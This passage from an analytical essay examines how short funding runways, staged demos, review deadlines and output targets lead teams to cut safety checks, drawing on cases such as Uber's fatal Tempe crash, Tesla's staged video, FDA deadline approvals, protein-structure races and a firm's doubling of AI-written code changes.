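Guedj and Scharfstein argue that managers with one product are reluctant to give it up. Shareholders want a Phase II trial only if the expected payoff, less the cost of the trial, exceeds what the company could get by stopping. A manager whose job and expertise depend on the drug has a further reason to continue. At a large company, senior managers choose among many drugs and don't usually care which one goes forward. A young company with little cash can run the trial only if outside investors agree to pay for it, but one with plenty of cash doesn't need their agreement.

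On this account, the funding round is a useful check because it stops some projects that managers would have continued, which is presumably what staged funding was meant to do. With more runway, the problem of managers continuing projects for too long would have been worse.

The gap between young and mature companies hardly changed when Guedj and Scharfstein allowed for the size of the market and the novelty of each drug. This suggests that the young companies were not simply taking sensible gambles on drugs with larger payoffs. Their drugs also sold less, with average first-year sales of $12.7 million against $99.7 million for mature companies' drugs, though only seven of the young companies' drugs reached the market.

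Reluctance to stop can't be the whole explanation, though. Advancing extra weak candidates lowers the success rate in Phase II, but it shouldn't reduce the number of good candidates that get through. Within the study's time limits, 16 percent of the candidates that started Phase I at mature companies reached Phase III, compared with 8 percent at young companies and 1 in 41 at young companies with more cash. The young companies may have started with weaker drugs or been less skilled at running trials. An earlier study that Guedj and Scharfstein discuss favoured the second explanation.

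Another explanation, from Laux, is that young companies distort the results investors see because they depend on outside money. That fits the difference between young and mature companies. It fits the difference in cash less well, because companies with more of their own money should have less reason to manipulate their results. It could still be right if some companies had a lot of cash because they had oversold their early results.

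The study also does not directly test the choice between A and B. Cash is only a rough guide to runway, although $30 million would have paid for about 20 months of research at the median young company. Guedj and Scharfstein left out 65 candidates from private companies, many of which probably had venture capital and were therefore most like the start-ups in question. And a company that moves a weak drug into Phase II is paying to verify it further. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that more cash always improves decisions, but it provides little evidence about whether short runways lead teams to methods they can't verify, especially as extra cash can also lead drug companies to develop more novel compounds.

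### Starsky Robotics

Starsky Robotics, a driverless-truck start-up founded in 2015, made a choice that resembles method A. Its trucks were to drive themselves on highways, monitored remotely by a person who would take over for the last few miles. This left fewer decisions to the software, so the company had fewer to show were safe.

Starsky spent almost two years on safety engineering, according to SlashGear. Engineers recorded and fixed failures, validated the system and prepared a backup before letting a truck drive with no one inside. Gizmodo reported that Starsky was the first company to run an unmanned heavy truck on a public highway, for nine miles in Florida, and the first driverless-trucking company to send the US Department of Transportation a voluntary safety self-assessment.

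The company closed in March 2020. Its co-founder and chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, explained why in a long post that FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure* quotes at length. He wrote that the trouble with safety work was that "all of that work is invisible". Competitors had impressed investors with software that could sometimes decide to change lanes or drive on ordinary streets. He estimated that getting from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable would take 10 to 1,000 times more work, but investors did not seem to mind. In an interview that Gizmodo quotes, he said that investors "measured progress on interesting features".

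Starsky also had trouble interesting journalists in safety. In January 2019, Seltz-Axmacher met his heads of safety and public relations to discuss how to make it exciting enough to cover. They had offered the self-assessment to a reporter they considered particularly smart, who wrote mostly about the remote driving.

His explanation for the investors' indifference is close to Stein's model. "Investors expect founders to lie to them," he wrote, so they had no reason to believe that the unmanned run had only a one in a million chance of a fatal accident. They were right to be cautious, because by the rule of three Starsky would have needed about 3 million such runs without a death to demonstrate that figure. It must have rested largely on engineering judgement. It was also about ten times the risk of a human driving the same nine miles, which is about one in 10 million at the death rate Kalra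 and Paddock used.

Investors had other reasons to turn Starsky down. Seltz-Axmacher wrote that they disliked its plan to operate its own trucks, which tends to be a low-margin business. He thought they preferred a $1 billion business with a 90 percent margin to a $5 billion business with a 50 percent margin. They were also losing interest in driverless vehicles after years of investing in them without a return, and disappointing share offerings had soured them on technology companies.

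Starsky's ordinary haulage business, which at one point had 33 trucks, was also in difficulty. The company told its drivers in December 2019 that falling freight rates had caused the business to lose money, according to FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations*. Trucking had by then been in recession for about 18 months. Seltz-Axmacher himself blamed "timing, more than anything else".

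*Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (Crowe, 2020) reported that Starsky had raised about $21 million in all, including $16.5 million in March 2018. TuSimple, a competitor, had raised about $298 million. A further $20 million round for Starsky fell through in November 2019, and a former executive told FreightWaves that the money ran out at the end of January 2020. Starsky's cash therefore lasted about 22 months after its last large round, nearly as long as the longer runway in the two-method example. The extra time did not help enough, perhaps because investors couldn't tell good safety evidence from a founder's assurances.

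All this comes from one founder, speaking after his company had failed. Founders in that position have an interest in believing they were too careful for their investors, and neither FreightWaves nor Crowe quotes an investor who turned Starsky down. The case is still useful evidence that visible features can count for more than safety work when a company raises money. Starsky kept to its approach until the cash ran out, so the case isn't an example of method substitution. If Seltz-Axmacher is right about the investors, their refusal to fund Starsky removed a company with a more checkable method from the field, and its competitors had no need to change their own methods.

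## What a demo shows and what it hides

Starsky's competitors impressed investors with software that could sometimes change lanes by itself. An investor who watches a truck do this learns that it is possible, but learns much less about how often the truck succeeds or what happens when it fails.

### A small sample, chosen by the presenter

A demo is a measurement with a very small sample. By the rule of three, a ten-mile ride in a self-driving car without a fault rules out only faults that occur more often than about once every 3.3 miles. The presenter usually picks the route, the time of day and the software version, so faults are less likely than on an ordinary drive. Viewers also miss some of the faults that do occur. A passenger feels any needless braking but can't tell that the software has failed to detect a man at the kerb, because nothing happens unless he steps out.

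A demo is faked when something other than the advertised system produces the result, as the SEC alleged of Theranos's demos for visitors. It is staged when the system does at least some of what the audience sees, but the presenter has arranged the conditions or picked the best attempt without saying so.

Tesla's 2016 self-driving video had a caption saying that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to Claims Journal (2023), Ashok Elluswamy, who directed the software for Tesla's driver-assistance system, later testified that the car had followed a predetermined route using 3D mapping and that drivers had taken control during test runs. When the team tried to show the car parking itself with nobody inside, it hit a fence. Neither Tesla nor its chief executive, Elon Musk, mentioned these mistakes in the video or in public comments, according to Fortune (2023).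 Elluswamy said the purpose was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". But the video showed the car stopping at a red light and pulling away at a green one, which the system could not yet do, according to Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023). The video was therefore misleading to anyone who thought it showed the product as it was.

Google's December 2023 video of its Gemini model seemed to show the model talking with someone as it watched them draw and play games. Google said afterwards that it had given the model still images from the footage and typed prompts. When the model recognised rock, paper, scissors, for example, the prompt had included a hint that the pictures showed a game. Google had disclosed under the video that it had cut delays and shortened answers, and it said the prompts and outputs were real. Like Tesla,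 it defended the video as an illustration of what people could build.

Leaving out failed attempts can make a very unreliable system look good. Suppose a car completes a route without help one time in ten. A team willing to film 22 attempts has a 90 percent chance of getting a clean run, and the film of that run will look just like one of a car that succeeds every time.

Disclosure would fix most of the problems with a staged demo. It helps less when an honest demo misleads, because the presenters may not know how their preparations affected failures that nobody sees.

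### A smoother ride in a more dangerous car

Driving software constantly has to decide whether to brake for what its sensors detect. Templeton (2018), in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, gives the example of a cluster of laser readings about five feet high, which could be a pedestrian or a swirl of leaves. Engineers can make the ride smoother by having the car brake only when the software is more certain. But unless the software also gets better at telling leaves from people, the car will brake for fewer of both.

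Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car brakes needlessly once every 5 miles and misses a pedestrian once every 100,000 miles. Its engineers suppress the less certain alarms, and the car now brakes needlessly once every 50 miles and misses a pedestrian once every 20,000 miles. An executive then comes for a 10-mile ride. If the needless braking happens at random, the executive's chances are as follows.

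| In a 10-mile ride | Before suppression | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of needless brakings | 2 | 0.2 |
| Chance of none | 14% | 82% |
| Chance of no more than one | 41% | 98% |
| Chance that the car misses a pedestrian | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The ride now has a tenth as many false alarms, but the car is five times as dangerous. The executive is six times as likely as before to have a perfect ride. Someone who thought they were equally likely to be in either version of the car should, after a perfect ride, be about 86 percent sure that they had been in the more dangerous one.

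If engineers had improved the car's perception software so that it braked needlessly once in 50 miles and missed a pedestrian once in 500,000 miles, the executive would almost certainly notice no difference from the dangerous version. To show that a car misses pedestrians less than once in 20,000 miles, the company would need to drive 60,000 miles without a miss, or 6,000 such rides.

Developers also have good reasons to suppress alarms. Needless braking is dangerous, since the driver behind may not stop in time, and test cars carry a human operator who can brake. If the operator brakes in time for 99 of every 100 pedestrians the software misses, the smoother car hits someone once in 2 million miles, but if the operator does so for only two in three, it hits someone once in 60,000 miles. The demo would also make operators look more reliable than they usually are because, as Templeton points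 out, the team's leaders would be acting as safety drivers that day.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

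The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software kept reclassifying her and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it did not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators they routinely encountered people doing so.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that it could check for a false alarm or the operator could take over. After that second, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. By then, braking within Uber's limits could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and prepared to slow down gradually. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false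 alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

The car would probably have hit her even without the delay, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that a car that started braking at once, within that limit, would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. The software needed to recognise the danger sooner. In Uber's simulation, a September 2018 version of the software began braking more than 4 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

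Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have saved Herzberg. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. But Uber had set this system to switch off whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and that the car's brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Bloomberg's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn't Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018), based on the preliminary findings, had reported that Uber wanted to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", a reason closer to the braking example. After the crash, Uber's engineers changed their radars' frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system should take priority, so the team could have kept this safeguard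 by spending some engineering time on it.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react. An operator who looks away a third of the time is roughly the one in the example who catches two pedestrians in three. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It did not list a demo or a deadline among the causes.

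### The ride for Dara Khosrowshahi

The evidence about a demo comes from employees, most of them anonymous, and from internal documents that reporters saw. When Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, he considered closing the self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. Matousek, in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free ride* (2018), relayed a New York Times report that the unit's cars were struggling to meet a target of 13 miles, on average, between interventions by the backup driver. Waymo had reported an average of more than 5,500 miles in California. A car that just met Uber's target would have had a slightly less than even chance of completing a ten-mile ride without an intervention.

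Khosrowshahi eventually decided that the programme had long-term value, but employees still wanted the April ride to show progress. According to Business Insider, the unit's leaders feared that he might still cancel the project and eliminate their jobs, which paid directors around $1 million a year. Eric Meyhofer, who ran the unit, liked to say that it needed to "sizzle".

In November 2017, a member of the product team circulated a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big public demonstration planned for the end of the year. The limit was not meant for Khosrowshahi's ride. Uber had an ordinary commercial reason to care about comfort, since an earlier demonstration had made a reporter carsick. But if, as Templeton thinks, most viewers will forgive one visible mistake but not three, the limit was also about right for impressing an audience.

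Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard by itself. They wrote that emergency actions carried "real-world risk" if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not attentive. A few weeks later, they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

The engineers' reason is credible. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not say how many of these followed needless braking, but it accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system still under development. Templeton also doubts that "disabled" is the right word, because if the emergency braking had never worked well enough to use, leaving it off was a consequence of immature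 software.

Matousek and Bort's sources attributed the decision partly to Khosrowshahi's ride, and one employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also make the car feel smoother. Both motives could have been present, but we can't tell from the two-day gap between the emails how much each mattered.

Accounts also differ on why Uber went from two operators in each car to one in autumn 2017. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the work and that the change let it run more cars. Wired's *I'm the Operator* (2022) reports that leaders were demanding that operators "crush miles", and that by late 2017 the cars were covering 84,000 miles a week. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that a person would typically work alone only when testing more mature software. Templeton reads Business Insider as confirming that the demo was behind the change,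 but its article mentions only the extra mileage. Autofile, drawing on the New York Times, reported that the planned launch in Arizona added to the pressure.

The mileage figures had some of the faults of a demo. Managers could see how far the cars had driven without human help, but an operator who hesitated to take control would improve that figure and make the test more dangerous. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider.

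People inside the company knew about problems that a short ride would probably have missed. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the self-driving truck division, warned executives by email that a car had been "damaged nearly every other day" in February, according to Fortune (2018). He asked them to bring back the second operator, Wired reported. Employees told Business Insider that the car did not always detect objects within a couple of metres, and one worried about a toddler in a car park. A passenger on a main road would have had no reason to notice such a problem. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lends the employees' account some support, because investigators noted that the car's close-range cameras and ultrasonic sensors were not in use at the time.

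Khosrowshahi never took the ride on public roads. Business Insider gave the crash as the reason, but Uber said he had cancelled his April visit for unrelated reasons (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*). Business Insider's *We have screwed up* reports that when employees asked about the investigation at a company meeting, Khosrowshahi said it was not "a true reflection" of the unit, but also said "We have screwed up". The pressure for demos continued after the crash, and in September 2018 the unit's leaders heard at a meeting that "We need to demonstrate something very publicly by 2019".

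If the insiders are right about the motive, Uber's change was more than window dressing, because it may have made the car more dangerous. Uber kept its method and changed how the car responded to alarms, so this was not method substitution. Its engineers reversed the change within the year. Tesla, by contrast, later replaced its method after a test ride.

### What demos are good for

Demos can reveal faults that appear only when parts run together. Uber's radars and Volvo's each worked separately but could interfere with each other in the same car. A deadline for running everything in one vehicle gives teams a reason to look for such conflicts, and it gives managers better evidence of progress than each team's own account.

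Demos are also good at exposing empty claims. A car that averages one fault every 5 miles will show at least one in 86 percent of 10-mile rides, but a car that averages one every 1,000 miles will do so in only 1 percent. A fault is therefore strong evidence against the car. A clean ride is much weaker evidence in its favour, because the worse car also completes about 14 percent of its rides without a fault.

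Open competitions make failures harder to hide. In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team with the fastest driverless vehicle over a desert course of about 142 miles. No vehicle finished, and the best covered a little over 7 miles. The following year, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. DARPA gave teams the exact route only about two hours before the start, and teams could not leave out a run in which their vehicle got stuck.

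The second race was good evidence that driverless vehicles could cross a desert, which many people had reason to doubt after the first, but it showed little about how reliable they were. By the rule of three, one 132-mile run without a failure shows only that a vehicle breaks down or gets stuck less than about once every 44 miles. The course also had no pedestrians or ordinary traffic.

### Making a demo count as evidence

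An investor or executive can learn more from a demo by agreeing on the conditions with the company beforehand. These should include the software version, the weather limits and a definition of failure, so that nobody can call a bad run practice afterwards. In the braking example, the engineers would also have to use the same alarm settings in the demo as in everyday driving.

The viewer should choose the route or task, preferably on the day. This makes rehearsal harder and lets the viewer ask for a rare event instead of waiting for one. Suppose someone steps into the car's path once in every 100 miles. The car with suppressed alarms then misses one such person in 200, and the original car misses one in 1,000. On a test track, 600 crossings by a moving dummy without a miss would rule out a rate of one in 200. At three minutes each, the crossings would take 30 hours and replace 60,000 miles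 of driving.

After the Tempe crash, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, ran a test of this kind by sending a dummy pushing a bicycle across the path of a standard Volvo with its emergency braking switched on. According to the NTSB, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The result applies only to people who look and move like the dummy, so the viewer should also vary the clothing, the lighting and the angle of approach.

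The company should report every attempt, including the practice runs. One clean run in a single attempt is a very different result from one in 22, even if the film is the same. Tesla could have put the number of attempts and interventions in its caption.

It should also count failures that passengers can't feel. The car can log every alarm the software suppresses and every time the operator takes over. In the braking example, the executive would find about two suppressed alarms in the log of a typical ride, both almost certainly for leaves or shadows. Over 100,000 miles, the engineers' change would suppress about 18,000 needless alarms and four for real people. To find those four, somebody has to go through the log of the whole test programme.

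## Measured effects of deadlines and output targets

Uber's engineers may have restrained the car's emergency braking partly because of the chief executive's ride, or they may have done so anyway. Nobody can rerun the project without the ride to find out. Researchers can get closer to an answer by comparing many similar decisions made under different amounts of time pressure. Much of this evidence comes from drug regulators and laboratory scientists, because they leave dated records and the quality of their work later becomes known.

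### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Until 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing new drugs. A law passed that year let it charge companies fees, which paid for more staff, and in return it had to review nine in ten applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement on existing treatments, and 12 months, later cut to 10, for other drugs. If the agency missed its goals, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

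Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the law's review deadlines applied, approvals clustered around them. By the study's estimates, a priority drug was about 17 times as likely to be approved in its sixth month of review as a drug at the same stage had been before the law. In the fourth month, it was only about twice as likely.

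The study then followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved after the law took effect, and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with the rest. The table gives the odds of later problems for the first group relative to the second. The ranges are 95 percent intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Later problem | Relative odds | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
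| New boxed warning, the most serious kind on a US label | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form leaves the market | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Relative odds of 6.9 would be a very large effect. If 2 percent of the other drugs later left the market for safety reasons, about 12 percent of the drugs approved just before a deadline would too. But safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is imprecise and the true effect could be much smaller.

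Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published an earlier version of this finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. FDA officials disputed the data in the same journal a few months later, and Carpenter and his colleagues issued a correction. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) cites the officials' reply, and a 2017 study that shares two authors with it, as challenges to the original result. The 2012 study covers a longer period and finds similar patterns with several statistical methods, but it isn't an independent replication, because it has the same lead author as the 2008 paper and covers much of the same period.

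The two groups of drugs may also have differed to begin with. The comparison group includes both drugs that reviewers found easy to review and approved early, and drugs they doubted and held back until the company had answered their questions. If the easy drugs were also safer, the drugs approved just before a deadline would look worse even if nobody had hurried. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's experience, but they couldn't observe what reviewers thought of each drug.

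If hurry caused the harm, it probably did so late in the review. A deadline doesn't shorten the main trials, because companies finish them before they apply, but reviewers settle the label, with its doses and warnings, near the end. In a 2003 survey by a government inspector, FDA staff worried about having too little time, and the inspector's report described a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under the new law were less likely to go before a committee of outside advisers. They were less certain that this drop was larger for drugs approved just before the deadline.

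All of this is test cutting by the regulator. The drug stays the same, but reviewers have less time to read the evidence or ask for advice. The same could happen to any regulator with a review deadline, including one that examines AI models before release. Deadlines may still have done more good than harm overall, because patients also got useful drugs sooner.

### What national holidays add

Public holidays are useful for separating the effect of hurry from differences between drugs, because a holiday falls on the same day for every drug in the country, however long each has been under review. Statutory deadlines are less useful for this because they fall at a set point in each drug's review, so a drug approved just before its deadline may differ from one approved earlier.

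Cohen and colleagues collected 3,312 US drug applications approved between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 approvals from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea up to 2014. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the US and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with a little over 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Regulators also approved about 50 percent more drugs in the last third of a month than in either of the first two.

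None of these dates carries a formal penalty. The FDA reports its output by a financial year that ends in September, so a quota would produce a surge in September instead of December. Cohen and colleagues think officials like to finish pending work before a natural break.

But December might be special for some other reason, such as the way drug companies plan their own years. National holidays help to rule this out. Thanksgiving is a major holiday in the US, and the FDA approved more drugs in the week before it than in any other week outside December. Regulators elsewhere showed no such surge. The week before Lunar New Year had a surge in the Asian countries but not in the US or Europe. An explanation based on worldwide company calendars or the season would have to account for a surge that appears only where officials are about to go on holiday. (The study counts Japan among the countries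 that celebrate Lunar New Year, although Japan has officially marked New Year on 1 January since the 1870s. If its regulator didn't rush, the surge in the other two countries was larger than the average suggests.)

The drugs approved in these surges also had more reported side effects. With the disease and year of approval held constant, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports in both the US and the EU, though the US figure is only marginally significant by itself. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving had more reports in the US, but not in the EU. There were no comparable data on side effects from Asia, so Cohen and colleagues could test only half of the prediction for Lunar New Year. As predicted, drugs approved before it in the US and the EU had no more reports than usual.

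Side-effect reports are a crude measure of safety because more popular drugs get more of them. Adjusting for US market size did not change the result. The December drugs were also no more novel than the others, though we would expect them to be if officials had saved their hardest cases for the end of the year. In years when December's share of approvals was 9 percentage points higher, each December drug had about 10 percent more reports, which is consistent with busier officials being less careful.

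There is no sign here that companies timed applications for their weaker drugs to exploit the predictable lapse in scrutiny during the December rush, let alone that they changed how they made their drugs because of it. With review limits of ten months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones, they would have applied in February or June respectively. Drugs submitted in those months had no more reports of side effects than others.

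Cohen and colleagues also made a rough estimate of the harm. The US and EU approved about 77 drugs each December, and drugs approved at other times had an average of 1,200 reports each. An extra 20 percent comes to about 18,500 reports a year. In the US, 7.6 percent of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths. Under other assumptions the total could reach 9,000. These figures are uncertain because people who take new drugs are often very ill, and a report of a death doesn't show that the drug caused it. The estimate also leaves out patients who benefited from a faster decision. Some haste might help if regulators are usually too cautious, though there is no obvious reason why the right amount of caution would fall in the week before Thanksgiving every year.

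Officials could also have cleared pending applications by rejecting drugs, but nobody would have seen any harm this prevented. Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials lean towards approval because it counts as output immediately, while side effects may take years to appear.

### Races to publish protein structures

Scientists competing to publish first don't know how long they have, because a rival may publish tomorrow or not at all. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines how this competition affects the quality of work in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The study covers X-ray crystallography, in which a laboratory grows protein crystals, records how they scatter X-rays, and fits a model to the data. Laboratories deposit their results in a public database, which scores each structure on measures such as the finest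 detail the data can distinguish.

Hill and Stein used 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind. To estimate how promising a project looked at the outset, they predicted how often other scientists would cite it, using facts its researchers could have known beforehand, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

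Among scientists in universities and industry, the promising projects were about 60 percent more likely to end in a race between teams. The time from collecting the data to depositing the structure, typically 1.8 years, was about two and a half months shorter for these projects, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The pattern held when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing fashionable proteins can't fully explain it.

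Promising proteins might just be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein compared these scientists with structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they lose less when someone else finishes first. If difficulty explained the lower quality of work on promising proteins, quality should fall by the same amount for both kinds of scientist.

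Work on the more promising proteins was lower in quality than work on the less promising ones, by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural-genomics groups and about 0.65 among the other scientists. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. On the least promising proteins, the structural-genomics groups and the other scientists did work of similar quality. The structural-genomics groups also spent longer on promising proteins, while the other scientists spent less time on them.

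The comparison is imperfect because the structural-genomics groups tended to work on smaller and simpler proteins, and their members may care somewhat about publishing first. If they do, part of the 0.26 is also an effect of competition, and 0.4 is too low. But 0.4 is too high if promising proteins are especially hard for university laboratories.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and varied the competitive pressure at random. Some read that a rival was almost certainly working on the same thing, and others read that there was probably no rival. Those with a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned fewer checks, but their average score on a list of six precautions was only 3.4 percent lower. Their scores for repeating the main experiment or running extra ones were between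 5 and 10 percent lower. More than 8,000 researchers in other fields answered the same questions, and the results were similar in most fields.

The survey measures intentions, and scientists may not like to admit to cutting corners. If their answers are accurate, though, the survey suggests that people under pressure can save a lot of time without giving up many of the checks they consider important. They may do so by working longer hours, putting other projects aside or writing a shorter paper.

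Rushed work is expensive to repair in this field because improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000 for a typical protein. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that the first team had rushed. Different assumptions about the cost of an experiment widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Later experiments eventually restored most of the lost quality, so the main loss was the money and effort spent on repeating the work. Slowing down would have been cheaper overall, but the first team would have risked losing the race, and other people's grants paid for the repairs.

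### A firm that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. The measure was completed pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it takes effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes.

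Output changed little when the order went out. It rose by about 12 percent when each developer started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. After accounting for company-wide changes each month, He and colleagues estimated the gain from AI at about 1.5 times a developer's earlier output. They also checked whether developers had gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but the typical change had grown from 35 lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes per developer had more than doubled.

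The number of changes across the company tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only 50%. The company made up the difference mostly with automated reviewers.

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
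| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Although there was much less human review, the share of changes that engineers later undid did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This may mean that the old reviews had caught little or that the automated reviewers caught as much, in which case the company dropped checks it didn't need.

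Revert counts capture only some of the benefits of review, though. Engineers revert a change when somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change, and finds it easier to undo than to repair. This usually happens quickly or not at all. But a reviewer may find a security hole that nobody would exploit for a year, or object to a design that would make the program harder to change. Review also teaches a second person how the code works, and revert counts don't measure whether anyone still understands it.

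Revert rates are an especially poor measure of rare failures. Suppose that one change in 5,000 opens a serious security hole, and that human reviewers would catch half of those in the changes they review. In 100,000 changes there would be 20 holes. Reviewers would catch about nine if they looked at 89 percent of the changes and about seven if they looked at 68 percent, so two more holes would get through. Even if engineers discovered and reverted both immediately, the share of reverted changes would rise by only 0.002 percentage points, too little to notice among the reverts for ordinary mistakes.

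The share of changes that were reverted also doesn't show that the total number of reverts grew. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers made about 1.4 times as many reverts as before, but 1.8 times as many changes. Users care how many faults there are, not what fraction of the company's changes caused them. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they say that reverts and quick fixes miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

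It is also unclear how much the target contributed to the thinner review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, which were not selected for having output targets. By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes made without AI throughout, so those reviews mainly declined in depth. Code that is easy to produce may therefore overload reviewers even if nobody has ordered more of it. The target may still have contributed by getting developers to adopt AI sooner, since most of them started using the company's main AI tool in the months after the order.

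### When a tighter deadline means fewer shortcuts

*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (Austin, 2001) shows with a formal model that adding slack to deadlines, as managers worried about shortcuts often do, doesn't always work, and that a very tight deadline can sometimes work better. The developers in the model care about quality but also fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers. Missing a deadline that almost everyone meets makes a developer look incompetent, but there is little stigma in missing one so tight that hardly anyone could meet it with careful work.

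In a simplified example with invented numbers, a developer who takes a shortcut is certain to meet the deadline but suffers a penalty of 20 from guilt and later trouble. A developer who works carefully may miss the deadline, and the blame for missing it is 100 multiplied by the proportion of careful developers who would have met it.

| Chance that careful work is late | Blame for being late | Expected blame for careful work | Expected loss if being late always costs 100 |
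|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 90 |

With a generous deadline, the expected blame is 9, which is less than what the developer would lose by taking a shortcut, so the developer works carefully. With a moderately tight deadline, the expected blame rises to 25 and the developer takes the shortcut. With a nearly impossible deadline, it falls back to 9 and the developer works carefully again. A manager who relaxed the nearly impossible deadline slightly, so that half the careful developers could meet it, would get more shortcuts.

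The last column shows why this offers little reassurance to a start-up. A company that runs out of money closes even if everyone agrees that its schedule was impossible. When the penalty for being late is always 100, tighter deadlines only strengthen the case for a shortcut. Launch dates fall between the two cases, because a customer may forgive a delay that the whole industry shares, but a contract may impose a penalty regardless.

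The effect also depends on what colleagues do. If most of them take shortcuts and finish on time, anyone who works carefully will stand out for being late, and the stigma returns. Managers therefore have to know how hard the deadline was to meet and judge people accordingly. One way to do this, which Austin's model supports, is for managers to keep a private estimate of the finish date, separate from the deadline. They can then plan around the estimate and don't have to treat every missed deadline as a failure.

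### Which premises the studies test

The drug studies are good evidence for the first premise, that people make decisions at particular dates. Cohen and colleagues add that a date can change behaviour even when missing it carries no penalty. A team may therefore hurry before a demo or the end of a quarter even if its investors would happily wait.

The evidence on the second premise, that visible performance determines the decision, is more complicated. Regulators' preference for approvals fits the premise, but explaining the preference this way is partly a guess about their motives. Structural biologists rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of their work in a public database, because much of the credit went to whoever published first. Better evidence of safety may not help a careful team much if investors see it but still reward the first company to launch.

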